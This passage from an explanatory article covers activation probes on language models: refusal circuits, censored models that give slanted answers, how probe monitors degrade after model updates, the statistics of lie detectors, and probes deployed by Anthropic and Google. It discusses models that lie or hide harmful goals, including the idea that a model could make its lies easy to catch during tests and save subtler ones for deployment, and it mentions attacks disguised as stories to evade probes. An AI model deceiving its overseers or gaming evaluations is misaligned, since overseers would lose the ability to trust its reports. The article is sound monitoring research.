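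However, some routing may exist before post-training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that three models with no post-training refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests, and that ablating a circuit with less than 1% of a model's parameters (under 70 million in a 7-billion-parameter model) reduced this to almost zero. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Reblitz-Richardson found a weak early version of the refusal direction before post-training. Its cosine similarity with the final direction was 0.155, compared with about 0.07 for a strong chance match. A low cosine is more meaningful here than between separately trained models because both directions come from the same model at different stages of training.

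Weng and colleagues also tested the connection between attention and feedforward layers on generated replies. They took the attention outputs from a harmful request and inserted them into the model's processing of a matched harmless one. Then they repeated the swap while resetting later feedforward layers to their original outputs. The table gives refusals per 100 harmless requests, as judged by a language model, with written reasoning turned off:

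| Model | No intervention | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, feedforward layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, most of the added refusals disappeared after the reset, so the attention signal seems to cause refusals largely through the feedforward layers. As a control, the team reset attention layers at the same depths instead, which removed much less of the change in the internal refusal score. In Qwen3-8B, the version with this control swapped attention in layers 16 to 19 and reset feedforward layers 20 to 23. Frank's gate (layer 17) and amplifiers (layers 22 and 23) fall within these ranges. Two different methods therefore point to the same part of the network, although one study used political questions and the other harmful requests.

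The reverse swap was less effective. Inserting attention outputs from harmless requests into harmful ones raised Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests only from 7% to 16%. Adding the harm signal can therefore cause many refusals, but removing it from a few layers leaves most refusals in place, perhaps because other layers carry copies of the signal.

Here too, a change in the internal measure did not always change the model's behaviour. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap changed the internal refusal score but not the number of refusals. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, it raised the number of refusals only from 7 to 9. Weng and colleagues made the swap just before the final answer, after the model had written its reasoning, so the model may already have settled on a response.

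*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a refusal needs many components. The researchers removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual layers. In Phi-4-mini, doing this to 11 of the 29 components before the layer they studied achieved 96.5% of the full effect. Two of the 11 were attention layers, including layer 13, where Frank found the gate, and the other nine were feedforward layers. Attention still supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and some feedforward layers worked against the refusal direction.

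OLMo-3-7B also spreads the writing of the refusal across many components. Reblitz-Richardson attributed 11.7% of it to the most important attention head, 45% to the top ten and 80% to the top 67. Feedforward layers contributed 38% of the total signal at the point where the model commits to a reply.

### Slanted answers and larger models

None of these experiments traces how a model produces a slanted answer. Direct attribution needs a set of words that identify the response, and a slanted answer can begin with the same words as an accurate one. This gap matters most for newer censoring models such as Qwen3.5, which slant their answers instead of refusing.

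Whether the model refuses or slants its answer also seems to depend on more than the strength of the political signal. When Frank added the same political direction to the control questions in Qwen3-8B, refusals reached 75% on the controls for Xinjiang, while the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong produced slanted answers and no refusals. This evidence is limited because there were only eight questions per topic and language models labelled the answers.

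The concept that leads to refusal may also vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests, but only along directions that represent moral content. In OLMo, widening the swap from three directions to 16 did not increase its effect on refusal, which stayed at about a quarter of the effect of a full swap, but its effect on moral judgements rose from 46% to 66%. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal for harm rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal, so its refusals seem to draw on much more of that content.

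For larger models, the evidence is limited to a search for candidate heads. Frank screened nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not knock out their gates or test their replies. In all four same-generation pairs, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. For example, the effect fell from 1.422 in Phi-4-mini to 0.083 in Phi-4. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, two screening methods picked different heads, one in layer 77 and the other in layer 26. The layer 26 head had no positive sufficiency.

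## Does a useful warning signal have to cause the behaviour?

A developer who only wants a warning may not need to trace the path from a detected topic to a refusal. A probe could warn of misbehaviour by reading something that merely accompanies it, just as a barometer predicts storms although moving its needle does not change the weather. Smith and colleagues give the example of interrogation, which works to the extent that people tend to be stressed when they lie, though they can lie without it. Similarly, a model might have a feature that separates true statements from false ones, whoever wrote them. That feature would help to detect lies even if it played no part in producing them.

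The main advantage of such a signal is that it needs little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

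A barometer can also mislead, because its reading falls when it is carried up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. It still measures air pressure correctly, but a low reading no longer signals a storm as it did at sea level. Further training can make a probe misleading in the same way, by changing how the model responds to a concept that the probe can still detect.

### When the refusals stop

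Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions, 100 of which are about censored topics. The chatbot refuses 80 of those 100 and none of the others. A topic probe flags exactly the 100 sensitive questions, so the developer concludes that a flagged question has an 80% chance of being refused. Then an update makes the chatbot give slanted answers instead of refusing. The probe still correctly flags the same 100 questions, but a flag no longer predicts a refusal. Something similar happened between Qwen3-8B and the Qwen3.5 models, which stopped refusing and slanted their answers while Frank's probes could still detect the topic.

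The probe scores and the refusal count could look the same if the update had made the chatbot answer all 100 questions accurately, so somebody has to read the answers. Once the developer has labelled the slanted answers, the old probe may predict them as well as it used to predict refusals. In that case, recalibration can repair the monitor if the developer knows which behaviour to look for.

Causal evidence from the old chatbot would not have prevented this failure. Even if ablating the probe direction had stopped all 80 refusals, the developer would have to repeat the necessity check on the new version because the update changed a later step.

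An update can also stop a probe from detecting its concept. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four safety monitors, trained on the original versions of two models, after 12 kinds of model update, without retraining them. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm, but fine-tuning often made the monitors worse. Some monitors were seven times as fragile as others, and the one for private information was the most fragile. Testing a probe on new labelled prompts would reveal this kind of failure, but not the change in our chatbot, because the probe would still classify every topic correctly.

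Pressure during training can also separate a signal from the behaviour it used to accompany, even if the model once relied on that signal.

### Causal features on unfamiliar inputs

Causal evidence may be more useful when the model stays the same and the inputs change. A feature that only correlates with correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so on new ones, while a feature the model uses to work out its answers is more likely to stay informative. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by trying to predict whether the model's answers were correct.

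In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The team used Distributed Alignment Search to find where the model stores the intermediate results it uses to answer. They then trained one linear probe on these causal features and another of the same kind on the last token of the prompt, a common default. On familiar prompts, both probes had an AUROC of 0.955. When the team replaced the dollar signs with lira signs, the AUROC fell to 0.627 for the last-token probe and 0.693 for the causal-feature probe.

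The paper reports ten such tests with altered prompts. In the six that involved price ranges, completing a sentence with the right name, or recalling facts, we calculate an average AUROC of 0.81 for the probe on the causal features and 0.70 for the probe on the last token. In the other four, the two probes scored almost the same, probably because the causal features were at the last token.

Huang and colleagues got better results with a method that intervenes on the model for every prediction. They copied the causal features from the new prompt into the model's runs on several prompts it was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. The method had an AUROC of 0.856 with the lira signs and was the best in eight of the ten tests. On average, it improved AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But it needs several extra runs of the model for each prediction,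 so it loses most of the compute savings of a probe.

These results support choosing features that the model uses, but a causal role did not guarantee good predictions. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model computing them easily whether or not its final answer is right. In one test, a probe on the causal features scored 0.665, while a probe on the rest of the activation scored 0.749. On an exam covering many subjects, there was little or no gain over using the model's own confidence.

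The study also predicted mistakes, not lies. The same comparison would be useful for deception. Yoo and Skapars found directions that carry over from one kind of deception to another, but they did not ablate those directions to test whether the model uses them.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much a developer needs to know about causes depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools. Auditors combine its output with other evidence, so a moderate correlation with lying is enough, as long as someone keeps checking that it still holds.

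Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal". A safety case could then rely on the detector not raising a warning. To justify this, developers need a reliable estimate of how often the detector misses a lie, and good reasons to think the estimate will hold in deployment.

An audit is meant to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if it were honest, and a perfect lie detector would then find nothing. But a model that carries out a long and careful plan probably has to be aware of its goal in many situations. A single dangerous action might be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but auditors who also knew that the model had a harmful goal would have reason to expect further attempts.

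Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. On GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, their best detector that did not read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even at detecting prompted lies.

### How often is an alarm right?

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Let p be the share of replies that are lies, d the share of lies the probe flags, and f the share of honest replies it flags. The chance that a flagged reply is a lie is

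dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

For the Apollo probe, the corrected detection rate on the role-playing test was 73.2%, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. For 100,000 replies, these rates give:

| | 1 reply in 100 is a lie | 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 732 | 73 |
| Honest replies flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 43% | 7% |
| Lies missed | 268 | 27 |
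| Share of unflagged replies that are lies | 0.27% | 0.03% |

Whether 7% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reads each flagged reply, they will find a lie in about one of every 15, compared with one in every 1,000 replies read at random. The signal saves them a lot of reading whether or not it causes the lies. If an alarm automatically blocks the reply, the system will block about 14 honest replies for every lie it stops. To make half the alarms right at this base rate, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.07% without missing any more lies.

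Some responses to an alarm are much more drastic than reading a reply. Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take a step such as pausing a deployment. The rates above would be weak evidence, since they come from role-play and ordinary requests and could be quite different in other conversations.

### What does silence show?

If one reply in 100 is a lie, 99.7% of the replies that the probe leaves unflagged are honest. This sounds impressive, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them. A fairer measure is how much the silence should change our minds. We multiply the odds of a lie by

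(1 − d) / (1 − f) = 0.268 / 0.99 ≈ 0.27

so silence cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were.

The strong hope concerns a model rather than a single reply. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. When we ask, the model denies having one, and the probe does not flag the denial. The odds that the model is lying fall from 1 to 0.27, which is a 21% chance. To get this down to 5%, the probe could miss no more than about 5% of such lies.

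The miss rate also has to apply to the kind of lie in question. The Apollo probe performed close to chance on models trained to lie. If it flagged 5% of their lies and 1% of honest replies, then the absence of a flag would only lower our estimate of the probability that a reply is a lie from 50% to 49%.

Asking again does not solve this, because a probe that can't detect a certain kind of lie will probably miss it every time. If the misses were independent, a probe that misses 26.8% of lies would miss ten in a row only about twice in a million attempts. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a capable model that notices it is being tested could make its lies easy to detect during the evaluation and save the subtler ones for deployment, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

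The absence of a warning signal would be strong evidence that a model is not lying if the model could not lie without producing the signal. This could be true whether the signal is part of how the model lies or an unavoidable by-product. Ablation can help establish that the signal plays a causal role, but other kinds of lie might depend on something else, so the absence of even a causal signal is informative only about lies similar to those tested.

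### Probes in production

Companies already use probes as monitors, for tasks much closer to the weak hope. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a linear probe to detect harmful content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it writes. The system smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token doesn't set it off. If the smoothed score is too high, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

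Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's alarms therefore didn't lead to a flag, but the probe was still useful because each alarm only triggered a second check. In about 198,000 attempts to get around the system, attackers found one serious weakness, and nobody found a method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

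In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. When choosing a threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests.

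A plain linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the average. If 100 harmful tokens each score 9 points higher than the rest, they raise the average of a 1,000-token prompt by 0.9, but that of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.001. Taking the peak of a moving average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines a small neural network with attention over short windows of text. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Sending the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the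 margins of error were wide.

A more recent probe detects harmful help from the model as well as harmful requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. A language model had labelled the passages, so these figures measure agreement with how that model applied the company's policy.

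None of the three systems is presented as detecting lies or hidden beliefs. Their labels depend on what a conversation contains, which a person can check by reading it. The Gemini probes don't have to predict what Gemini will do, because a request for help with a cyberattack is worth flagging whether the model would refuse or comply. A probe can therefore flag such requests correctly even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads.
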